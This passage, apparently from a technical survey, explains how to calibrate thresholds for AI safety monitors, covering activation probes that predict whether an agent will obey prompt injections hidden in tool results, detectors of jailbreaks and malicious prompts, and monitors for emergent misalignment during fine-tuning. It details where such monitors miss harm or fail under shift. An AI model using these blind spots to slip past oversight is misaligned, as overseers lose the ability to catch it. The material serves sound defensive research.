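*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tests safety classifiers on instructions to robots, with thresholds set from a small calibration set. Thresholds chosen on benign chat prompts might not have suited such instructions, so the researchers chose new ones using 71 benign robot instructions, allowing one (1.4%) to raise an alarm. With one alarm in 71, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6.5%, at 95% confidence. The researchers included this uncertainty in their confidence intervals because each threshold depended on the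 one or two highest-scoring instructions. When they allowed seven of the 71 (9.9%) to raise an alarm, the classifiers flagged up to 13 of 51 other harmless instructions (25%).

### Calibrated monitors in use

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both corrections on monitors that watch a model's output as it appears. After each step, a separate model called a verifier estimates how likely the output is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate drops below a threshold. The unit is the whole output, so one low estimate on a safe output counts as a false alarm. For the high-probability version, they used the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, a general-purpose formula that is a little stricter than the binomial sum. In the example with 1,000 units, it would permit 3 false alarms instead of 4.

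The experiments used three data sets. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a wrong solution counted as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B solved 26%. The verifier was a model trained to check individual reasoning steps. Anthropic's red-teaming data contain conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model, and Llama Guard was the verifier. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and its verifier had been trained on that data set to recognise harmful text token by token.

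Both methods kept false alarms within their targets on all three. Schirmer and colleagues compared them with two versions of e-valuator, a more elaborate method that trains a separate classifier for each step and keeps a running total of the evidence that an output is unsafe. One version exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on the Mistral solutions.

The simple thresholds also flagged wrong solutions faster. On MATH they did so about halfway through the solution on average, well before e-valuator, although e-valuator caught somewhat more of them. The average delay counts only the unsafe outputs that a method caught, so a monitor that catches only the obvious cases can look fast. The high-probability threshold caught fewer wrong solutions than conformal risk control, as expected.

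The guarantees require the calibration and deployment cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of what we observe. The high-probability bound also requires independent cases. Schirmer and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same distribution, so their results confirm that the methods work under that condition but don't show what happens when it fails. An operator can easily break this condition by admitting new users, allowing longer sessions or, as in Shire and Kim's study, updating the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of shift by reweighting the calibration cases, but this requires knowing how the traffic has changed.

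### Good rankings under tight budgets

Gao applied the order-statistic rule at 95% confidence to monitors in four settings. In each one, Gao compared a monitor that reads only the visible text, a probe, and a joint monitor that combines the two.

In Models Under Pressure, the monitor judges whether a request is high-stakes. In the LASR setting, it predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B is about to refuse a request. AgentDojo is a simulated workplace in which attackers hide instructions in the results that an agent's tools return, and the monitor predicts whether the agent, Qwen2.5-7B, will carry out those instructions. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent uses customer-management software, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will fail at its task. The table gives the results for the joint monitor.

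| Setting | Calibration units | AUROC | False positives and detection, 5% budget | False positives and detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had decided beforehand that a useful monitor should detect at least 80% at both budgets, and none did. Adding activations to the text-only monitor still helped in the first two settings, raising detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR. Some of the LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that did not, the joint monitor still detected 71% and 77% at the two budgets.

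On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 benign calibration units and could not set a threshold, because even a 10% budget requires 29. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, which is the only reason its false-positive rate was zero.

On AgentDojo, the agent attempted each case ten times. Gao took the highest score among the attempts where the agent ignored the hidden instructions as the case's benign score, and the highest among those where it obeyed them as the harmful score. A case with both kinds of attempt received both scores. The test had 75 cases with a benign score and 38 with a harmful one.

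One probe, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. At the threshold for a 5% budget it detected none of the 38 harmful cases, and at 10% it detected four. Zero detections in 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. A few benign cases with very high scores hardly change the AUROC, which compares typical harmful attempts with typical benign ones, but they can push the threshold above every harmful score. For the 5% budget, the threshold had to be at least as high as 99 of the 100 benign calibration scores, each of which was the highest from up to ten attempts.

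The main monitors on AgentDojo had a different problem. At thresholds meant to limit false positives to 10%, the probe on the last token of the prompt flagged 14 of the 75 benign cases (18.7%), and the text-only and joint monitors flagged 15 (20.0%). The calibration was correct and gave an upper bound of 8.9% on the false-positive rate. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms from the probe would have been 0.17%. This suggests that the distribution shifted between the two sets, but it doesn't identify the cause. Gao had put different user tasks in each set, which is necessary for testing how a monitor handles new tasks.

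The share of benign cases flagged also varied by kind of work. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor flagged 14.3% of benign cases in the simulated Slack workspace and none elsewhere, or 2.7% overall. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated for a 10% budget, the joint monitor flagged 11.8% of benign cases instead of 20.0%. A threshold calibrated for ten attempts per case therefore should not be reused for a product that makes only one.

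Gao also tried training a LASR probe to rank cases well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% false-positive budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory result on test data Gao had already seen, and a version aimed at 5% lowered detection from 72% to 57%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that the detectors with the best overall ranking were not always the best at low false-positive rates. It makes sense to compare detectors at the budget the operator will use.

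These numbers are too small to show how often activation monitors fail in general. Gao fixed the design in advance only for AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, and both tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. AgentDojo covered a single type of attack and had 38 harmful cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required. The results support the claim that calibration can fail to transfer to new tasks more strongly than they support any of the detection rates.

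### Why the budget does not limit misses

A monitor that flags 5% of sessions at random meets a 5% false-positive budget but catches only 5% of harmful sessions. Every guarantee about false positives still applies to it, because the formulas behind those guarantees don't include harmful cases.

Real monitors with the same false-positive rate also differ widely in how much they detect. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier on Mistral's mathematics solutions with the probability that Mistral itself gave to the least likely token in each step. At a target of about 30% false alarms, this lowered detection from over 90% to about 50%, although the false-alarm guarantee was the same. With Llama Guard on the red-teaming data, detection levelled off below 80%, while the specially trained verifier on FineHarm came close to 100%. The detector that Chen and colleagues built from safe data also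 did much better on some models than on others.

An operator who wants to limit misses can calibrate on harmful cases in the same way, and the sample size in the formula is then the number of harmful units. To promise with 95% confidence that at most 5% of harmful cases will be missed, the operator needs at least 59 independent harmful cases from the target conditions. When Schirmer and colleagues calibrated for misses on MATH, the miss rate stayed at its target, but low targets led to high false-alarm rates.

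## Building a stand-in validation set

Before release, an operator rarely has the 59 harmful cases from the target conditions that a 5% limit on misses requires, but can tune on a proxy validation set instead. Benign stand-ins are fairly easy to find. Developers can replace a product's own traffic with public collections such as WildChat, or with OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful, and developers of agents can simulate unfamiliar environments. For harmful cases, developers can use known threats, treat a withheld class of data as new, generate artificial anomalies, or hold out a whole data source.

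Stand-ins must resemble the real cases more closely when a developer is setting a threshold than when choosing between two detectors. For choosing a detector, it is enough that the better one performs better on the stand-ins, but for setting a threshold, the stand-ins must also receive realistic scores. If artificial harmful cases score too high on every detector, the better detector may still perform better, but a threshold set on those cases will probably be too high and miss real harmful cases.

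### Other known threats

Dang and colleagues tested how well a monitor works against one threat when developers have tuned its threshold on others. Each monitor should reject the images that an image classifier gets wrong and accept the rest. They attached four kinds of monitor to each of six neural networks, two for each of three collections of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which shows house numbers), for a total of 24 monitors. Two kinds compare the network's internal features for an image with those for the training images, and the other two use the network's output, such as the probability of its most likely label.

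The researchers tested each monitor against nine threats, one at a time. Three were collections of images whose labels the network had never learned, three were brightening, pixelation and blurring, and three were adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it. For each of the 216 pairs of monitor and threat, the researchers chose a threshold on each of four tuning sets. One set contained only ordinary images, and the other three added examples of the threat being tested, the other eight threats, or all nine. They then tested each threshold on ordinary images and examples of the threat being tested that were in none of the tuning sets.

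They also needed a measure of a good threshold. One was the geometric mean of recall and specificity, or g-mean:

$$\sqrt{(1-\text{miss rate})\,(1-\text{false-positive rate})}.$$

The other was F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of rejections that are right. At first, the threshold with the best F1 rejected every test image in 116 of 864 runs. This can happen when most cases in the tuning set are errors. If 90% are errors, rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.95. To correct for this, the researchers repeated cases from the smaller group until the numbers of errors and correct cases were closer. The g-mean doesn't have this problem because it is zero when the monitor rejects everything.

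Tuning on ordinary images plus the actual threat gave the best thresholds under both measures. When the tuning set already contained the other eight threats, adding the actual threat made no detectable difference, because its examples were a small minority of the set.

When the actual threat was missing, using the other eight improved thresholds chosen by F1 but worsened those chosen by g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared thresholds tuned on ordinary images by g-mean with thresholds tuned on the mixture of threats by F1. Those tuned on ordinary images did better on g-mean, and there was no significant difference on F1. The researchers therefore recommend tuning on ordinary images by g-mean when developers don't know which threat to expect. Their tests compare rankings across the 216 pairs, so they show which approach did better more consistently, but not by how much.

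Thresholds chosen by g-mean also scored higher on F1 and g-mean than those set by the conventional 5% false-alarm limit, whichever tuning set the researchers used. The 5% thresholds rejected fewer correct predictions, as intended. An operator with a strict limit can't simply switch to g-mean, because it doesn't account for how many false alarms reviewers can handle.

Pooling unrelated threats does harm because it spreads out the monitor's scores, both for images it should accept and for images it should reject. A brightened photograph can score high because it looks unlike the training images, yet still get the right label. An adversarial image that fools the network can score low because it looks almost unchanged. Dang and colleagues plotted one example, a monitor facing a single type of attack. Choosing the threshold by F1 on the pooled threats set it too low, to catch the low-scoring errors,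 and choosing it by the g-mean set it too high, to keep the high-scoring correct images.

Both effects appear in a simple example with normal distributions. Suppose benign scores follow N(0,1) and scores for the actual threat follow N(3,1). The g-mean is highest at a threshold of 1.5, which flags 7% of benign cases and catches 93% of harmful ones. If the validation set replaces the actual threat with equal numbers of a subtle one, N(1,1), and an obvious one, N(5,1), the average harmful score is still 3, but the best threshold falls to 1.05, which flags 15% of benign cases. If instead the harmful cases match the actual threat but half of the benign ones are odd inputs that follow N(2,1), the best threshold rises to 2.04, and the monitor catches only 83% of the actual threat.

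The recommendation is harder to apply to misuse. The ordinary images already included cases the monitor should reject, because the classifiers got 7% to 8% of CIFAR-10 images and 27% of CIFAR-100 images wrong. Ordinary questions also provide such cases for a language model's abstention rule, since the model gets some of them wrong. But benign prompts contain no misuse, so developers cannot calculate a misuse monitor's recall or g-mean without adding some known threats. Dang and colleagues think threats from a narrow category close to the expected one might work better than a broad mixture, but they did not test this.

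They also used only small image classifiers, and threats such as pixelation have no obvious counterpart in text. Later work on language models has studied the related question of whether a detector and its threshold still work on data sets not used for tuning.

### Withheld classes

Developers who have several classes of familiar data can pretend that one of them is new. *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection* (Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez, 2023) does this for SHELS, an image classifier that must detect kinds of objects it has never seen. SHELS measures how similar an image is to each class it knows. By default, it treats an image as new if the image's similarity to the closest class is more than one standard deviation below that class's average. The number of standard deviations, η, is the setting to tune.

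For each known class, Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez train a model on the other classes and find the η that best separates them from the withheld one. They use the average of these values to detect the first truly new class. When that class arrives, they find the η that would have been best for it, average that with the old value, and use the result for the next class.

They started with five random classes out of ten and added the others one at a time. The table gives results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with η chosen by g-mean. Accuracy here is the average of the share of known digits that the system classified correctly and the share of new digits that it detected. For the last column, they used the new class itself to choose η.

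| Known classes | Default, η = 1 | Withheld classes | New class itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.4% | 91.8% (η = 1.56) | 92.9% (η = 1.55) |
| 6 | 68.0% | 76.8% (η = 1.56) | 83.1% (η = 1.17) |
| 7 | 50.9% | 57.7% (η = 1.36) | 61.8% (η = 0.59) |

The withheld classes gave almost exactly the right η for the first new digit. After that, the best η fell faster than the running average, which dropped only from 1.56 to 1.36 when the best value for the next class was 0.59. None of the three improvements over the default was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers chose η by average accuracy instead of g-mean, the method did worse than the default on the first new digit (88.1% against 91.7%), because it detected 81% of new images instead of 97%.

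The method assumes that the next class will differ from the known classes about as much as they differ from one another. This is reasonable for digits. A developer of a misuse classifier could withhold cyberattacks from training and see whether the classifier still flags them, but would learn little about how it handles a threat that differs more from the known categories than they do from one another. The method also requires training an extra model for each withheld class.

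### Synthetic anomalies

A developer with only normal data can make artificial anomalies from it. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023) do this for images in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*. They split a small set of normal images in two, turn one part into anomalies, mix these with the untouched part, and choose the detector with the highest AUROC on the mixture.

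Two methods of making artificial anomalies need no training and no knowledge of real anomalies. One copies a patch of an image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image. The other uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to blend two normal images into one with realistic textures but the wrong details. In the study that tried both, 20 normal images were enough to make 100 artificial anomalies.

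Fung and colleagues used the artificial anomalies to choose among ten detectors on 329 tasks, such as telling one species of bird from others or spotting defective products. The table shows the chosen detectors' average AUROC on the type of real anomaly that was hardest to detect in each task.

| Images | Always the largest model | Chosen with blended images | Chosen with pasted patches | Best model |
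|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.653 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.826 |
| Flowers | 0.956 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| Industrial products, MVTec-AD | 0.716 | 0.670 | 0.678 | 0.785 |
| Industrial products, VisA | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.674 | 0.752 |

The blended images were useful for birds and flowers. Using them, Fung and colleagues picked the best detector in 66 of 200 bird tasks, while always choosing the largest model picked the best one in 11. On MVTec-AD, both kinds of artificial anomaly led to worse choices than always choosing the largest model.

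The likely reason is that anomalies differ from normal images in different ways. An image of a different species differs all over, as a blended image does, while an industrial defect may be one bent pin on a chip, which is closer to a pasted patch. Fung and colleagues found that real defects overlapped with normal products in the detectors' internal features, which makes them hard to detect in the first place. A developer who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like can't know which kind of artificial anomaly to make.

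Anomalies that are too easy to detect don't help you choose a detector. When Fung and colleagues used photographs from an unrelated collection as stand-in anomalies, nearly every detector had an AUROC close to 1, and the ranking had almost no relation to performance on real anomalies. More data does not fix this. In the tasks where blended images gave a good ranking, using only the five hardest images worked about as well as using the full set, although ten detectors are too few to measure this precisely.

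Fung and colleagues chose detectors but did not set thresholds. They looked for a mathematical guarantee that artificial anomalies would rank detectors in the same order as real anomalies, but found no useful one. For text, a developer could ask a language model to rewrite benign requests as harmful ones, though these may also be easier to spot than the requests attackers write.

### Whole sources held out

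Classes within one data set usually share a format and a method of collection. Target data may differ in both, so a stricter test withholds a whole source. Researchers in domain generalisation, who study how models perform on kinds of data they were not trained on, call this leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes it as one of three selection methods already in use. For each candidate setting, the developer trains one model per source, leaving that source out, and tests the model on it. The developer then retrains on all the sources, using the setting with the best average score.

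The method assumes that the target is another random draw from the population that produced the existing sources. The usual alternative is pooled validation, in which the developer holds back some data from every source and assumes that the target data will resemble the source data.

Pooled validation did better in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments. Across seven image data sets, models with ordinary training reached an average accuracy on unseen domains of 67.0% when the researchers chose settings by pooled validation, 63.8% when they left domains out, and 68.9% when they used an oracle. Most of the difference between the first two comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial data set where the link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. Without it, the averages are 69.5% for pooled validation and 68.7% for leaving domains out.

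Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so leaving one out for validation means training on the other alone. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoids leave-one-out validation partly because it removes a lot of training data when there are few domains, and partly because it takes many training runs when there are many. Reserving one fixed source only for validation, as *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does, takes fewer runs. In some of that paper's experiments, the reserved source lay between the training and test data in how strongly a misleading pattern predicted the label. A developer has to know roughly how the target data will differ from the training data to arrange this.

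These results are about choosing a model, not estimating its accuracy. Pooled validation can pick a good model and still greatly overstate how accurate it will be on a new source.

### Malicious prompts from unseen sources

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the size of this overstatement for detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin combined 18 public data sets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) and attempts to extract a password. The benign ones include general questions and company emails. The main detector was a probe on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

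The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every source supplies both training and test prompts. Fomin then trained it on all the sources but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each source. AUROC fell to 0.912, so the chance that a benign prompt outscores a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For probes on three other models, AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

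Part of the drop may come from how Fomin combined the results. After Fomin merged two similar data sets, there were 17 sources, and 11 of them have no AUROC of their own because they are entirely malicious or entirely benign. The overall AUROC therefore compares scores from different probes, and it is lower if one probe's scores run higher than another's. But accuracy can also drop sharply on a single source. On one called jayavibhav, it was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that source and 69.1% when it had not. On another, called safeguard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

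At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. It flagged 0.4% of the benign questions in Dolly and 17% of the emails from Enron. The results also depended on the model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 99% of the prompt injections in InjecAgent, and the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Leaving out one data set can be too lenient a test if a similar one stays in the training data. When Fomin withheld all harmful requests, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Withholding all jailbreaks or all indirect prompt injections changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. Fomin also found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in another data set. All of these were benign, so the held-out benign sources were not entirely new to the probe.

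An obvious explanation for the gap is that the probe had learned to recognise which data set each example came from. If every example in a data set is malicious, any feature that identifies the data set also predicts the label. A separate classifier trained on the same activations identified the correct data set 89% of the time.

To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, only a few of them active at once, that people can often interpret. Fomin trained a probe on these features and checked how much of each feature's weight survived when a source was missing:

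$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

where *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight of feature *j* after training on all the sources and *w*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>(−*i*)</sup> is its weight without source *i*. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if *r*<sub>*j*</sub> was below 0.5, meaning that it lost more than half of its weight when some source was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts. Eight of these were active about equally often on malicious and benign prompts. The other six were much more active on malicious prompts, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made them look trustworthy. The count depends on the cut-off, and runs from 14% of the 50 features at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

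Removing the 14 features changed AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close it:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on held-out sources, in points |
|---|---|
| Training the detector so that its features do not reveal the source | +0.4, but unstable |
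| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Giving small sources more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with milder weights | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting shortcut features to zero (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Removing the directions that identify the source raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of email attacks and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a source also helps to identify attacks, so a developer can't delete the source information and keep all the information about attacks. Fomin tuned these remedies only to a reasonable extent, and better versions may exist.

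The best threshold varied even more than accuracy. Fomin found that the threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the held-out sources that mix malicious and benign prompts. The share of malicious prompts in each source explains some of this variation. BIPIA, one of the two sources with a best threshold of 0.01, is 95% malicious, so flagging everything in it would give an F1 of 0.98. The other, deepset, is only 37% malicious, so its low threshold has more to do with the scores themselves.

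A fixed limit on the false-alarm rate avoids that distortion, but the share of attacks caught then depends heavily on the limit. At thresholds that flagged 3% of the benign prompts, the probe caught 56% of jailbreaks and 60% of indirect prompt injections. At thresholds that flagged 0.4%, it caught about 20% of each.

### Held-out seeds and held-out data sets

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after someone fine-tunes a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks for it during fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and measure how far its activations have moved along seven directions linked to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A random forest,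 which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate is above 6%.

For calibration, the researchers fine-tuned four models on four data sets, with three random seeds each. Each seed gave a different sample of 1,000 examples from the same data set. When they trained the monitor on two seeds and tested it on the third, its balanced accuracy (the average of its detection rate and the share of safe checkpoints it left alone) was 94.7%. It was only 71.7% when they held out a whole data set instead. They used the seeds to choose the 6% threshold and the data sets to check whether the monitor generalised.

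Most of the errors came from a few combinations. With the bad medical advice held out, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for LLaMA and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. None of the other calibration sets had raised the rate above 6% for Qwen or Gemma. A random forest can only average rates it has seen in training, so it could not predict a rate above 6% for these two models, whatever their activations.

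The final test went much better than results on the held-out data sets had suggested. Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitors on all four calibration sets and tested them on three new ones. The monitors were 98.1% accurate, missing 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 2.0% of safe ones. But two of the new sets contained harmful advice, much like the medical advice that was now back in the calibration data, and the third did not make any of the models dangerous.

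To test the monitor on a less familiar threat, Nghiem and colleagues withheld every data set of harmful advice from calibration. The monitor then missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints from those sets. When they also removed a set that encourages reckless extreme sports, it missed 68.0%. The exception was Mistral, where it missed only about 2% because the other calibration runs included plenty of dangerous checkpoints. They conclude that having some dangerous examples matters in addition to having examples on the same subject, though removing a data set also changes the calibration data in other ways. Before attributing a poor result to a new source, a developer should count the harmful cases left in the training data after removing that source.

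The researchers also built a matched stand-in from the extreme sports data. For each dangerous answer, GPT-4o wrote a harmless answer to the same prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned models on one version or the other. The monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. When each source is entirely malicious or entirely benign, the subject and prompts can reveal the label. Matching prevents this, although GPT-4o's writing style could still reveal the label.

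As in Shire and Kim's study of model updates, the ranking of cases was more stable than the threshold. When Nghiem and colleagues paraphrased the prompts they had used to find the seven directions, AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984, but the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. When they applied the monitor to full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, AUROC stayed above 0.92, but the monitor missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints.

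### Reporting the spread of thresholds

The best threshold can differ so much between sources that an operator most needs to know the spread, which an average over held-out sources hides. The following procedure reports that spread.

1. Remove duplicates, and group sources that share an author, a template or a method of collection. Hold out each group as a whole.
2. Set aside a benign reference set that no detector trains on. Retraining changes the scale of the scores, so record every threshold as the share of the reference set that it flags.
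3. Fix the false-alarm budget before looking at any results. Avoid F1, which changes with the share of harmful cases in a source.
4. For each benign group, train the detector without it and find the threshold that meets the budget on that group.
5. For each harmful group, train the detector without it and record the detection rate at each of the thresholds from step 4. Note how many harmful cases remained in training.
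6. Report the lowest, middle and highest thresholds, with the worst error rates at each. Then train the final detector on all the groups and use the reference set to convert the chosen threshold to its scale.

Suppose that every group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Four benign groups have means of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and three harmful groups have means of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The reference set follows N(0,1), and we assume for simplicity that retraining leaves the scores unchanged. With a budget of 1%, the four benign groups need thresholds of 2.33, 2.53, 2.83 and 3.33.

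| Threshold | Share of reference set flagged | Highest false-positive rate in any benign group | Detection rates in the harmful groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, 2.33 | 1.0% | 9.2% | 57%, 88%, 99% |
| Average, 2.75 | 0.3% | 4.0% | 40%, 77%, 96% |
| Highest, 3.33 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 20%, 57%, 88% |

The average threshold exceeds the budget fourfold in one benign group and still misses 60% of one kind of harm. An operator who must keep to 1% for every group of users needs the highest threshold, which may catch only a fifth of the cases of an unfamiliar threat. Measuring a share as small as 0.04% requires a reference set of well over 10,000 cases.

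The highest threshold needed by any of the benign groups may also be too low for new users. The ranking argument behind conformal risk control applies to whole groups. If the target is a random draw from the same population as *n* benign groups, the chance that it needs a higher threshold than all of them is about 1/(*n* + 1), or 20% for four groups. The same reasoning applies to the lowest detection rate among harmful groups only if new threats arise independently of the monitor, so it does not cover attacks designed to evade the monitor.

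## Choosing among detectors with unlabelled target data

An operator who can collect raw traffic can compare detectors on real but unlabelled inputs instead of stand-ins. Suppose a team has trained 200 probes with different layers, training sets and learning rates. All of them work well on labelled source data, but some will do much worse in the target conditions. A validator scores each probe without using target labels, and the team deploys the one with the best score.

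Most evidence about validators comes from domain adaptation, where a typical algorithm minimises

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{adapt}}.$$

The first term is the model's classification error on source data. The second measures how much source and target data differ in the model's internal features, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Developers cannot check target accuracy to choose λ or decide when to stop training, so each algorithm produces many candidates, including checkpoints saved during training. Researchers have mainly tested validators on image classifiers, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety monitors.

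### Validators and the cases that fool them

Source accuracy is the simplest validator. It is the share of *N* held-out source cases for which the prediction ŷ matches the label *y*:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

Selecting models by source accuracy can reject useful adaptation when source and target differ. In their 2022 benchmark, Musgrave and colleagues tested this method on DomainNet126, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. It ranked most candidates correctly but put the unadapted model first, probably because adaptation slightly lowers source accuracy. With the adaptation algorithm DANN, the models it chose averaged 50.3% accuracy on the target images, the same as with no adaptation, while those chosen by an oracle using target labels averaged 57.2%.

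Entropy uses the target inputs instead. If a candidate gives input *i* the probability *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> of belonging to class *j*, the uncertainty of that prediction is

$$H(p_i) = -\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij},$$

and the validator prefers the candidate with the lowest average. The idea is that a model suited to the target data will make confident predictions. But a monitor that gives every prompt a zero probability of harm also has an entropy of zero.

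Two other validators reward diversity as well, so that a model gains less by putting everything in one class. Information maximisation computes

$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i),$$

where *p̄* is the average prediction. Batch nuclear-norm maximisation (BNM) arranges the predictions in a matrix with one row per input and adds up its singular values. Both scores are highest when predictions are confident and spread evenly over the classes, which makes sense if the classes are about equally common. Harmful prompts are usually rare. The table compares three imaginary detectors that make fully confident predictions about 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful.

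| Detector | Accuracy | Average entropy | Information maximisation, in bits | BNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags exactly the 10 harmful prompts | 100% | 0 | 0.08 | 34.6 |
| Flags nothing | 99% | 0 | 0 | 31.6 |
| Flags 500 prompts at random | 50% | 0 | 1 | 44.7 |

Both diversity validators choose the detector that flags prompts at random, and entropy cannot tell the three apart.

Reverse validation, also called circular validation, trains an adapted model from source to target and uses its predictions as labels for the target data. It then trains a second model, *g*, in the opposite direction, and the score is that model's accuracy on the real source labels:

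$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = y_i].$$

The second model can cancel out the first model's errors. If the first matches harmful source cases with benign target cases and vice versa, the second can undo the swap and score 100%. The method also doubles training time, and it normally scores a whole training run, so developers need another validator to choose a checkpoint.

Clustering scores assume that cases of the same class lie close together in the model's features. ClassAMI, which Musgrave and colleagues introduced, groups the target features into clusters and measures the mutual information between the clusters and the predicted labels, with an adjustment for chance. V-measure makes a similar comparison:

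$$V = \frac{2hc}{h+c}.$$

Here *h* is high when each cluster contains only one predicted class, and *c* is high when each predicted class falls into only one cluster. Neither score depends on what the classes are called, so a detector that swaps every harmful and benign label gets the same scores as a perfect one. Both scores can also be high for a detector that draws the wrong distinction, such as one that flags all code when the prompts fall most naturally into code and conversation.

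Soft neighbourhood density (SND) looks at how close target inputs are to one another. It computes the cosine similarity *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> between the features of each pair of inputs, then turns each input's similarities into probabilities:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}.$$

The setting τ controls how much the closest neighbours dominate. The score is the average entropy of these probabilities, and a high score should mean that each input has many close neighbours. But the highest possible score, log(*N* − 1), goes to a model that gives every input the same features and so cannot tell them apart. This failure is common in practice. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found that SND chose a model with chance-level accuracy on all eleven of their tasks, for example 10% on a task with ten digits.

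### Reweighting the source data

Importance-weighted validation returns to the labelled source data but gives more weight to cases that are more common in the target. Let the loss ℓ(*x*) be 1 if the model makes a mistake on input *x* and 0 otherwise, and let *p*<sub>S</sub>(*x*) and *p*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) be the frequencies of *x* in the source and target. If each source case has the weight *w*(*x*) = *p*<sub>T</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>S</sub>(*x*), then

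$$\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,\ell(x)] = \sum_x p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_T(x)\,\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_T[\ell(x)].$$

The weighted average of the source errors is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target error rate, but only under covariate shift and only if the source covers all the target inputs.

For example, suppose a monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% on short prompts and 8% on long ones. Half of the benign source prompts are short and half are long, so the overall rate is 4.5%. In the target conditions, 20% are short and 80% are long. Short prompts get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and long ones get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the estimate is

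$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 1.6 \times 8\% = 6.6\%.$$

Weighting can change which detector looks best. A second monitor with a 5% false-positive rate on all prompts looks worse than the first on the source data but better after weighting.

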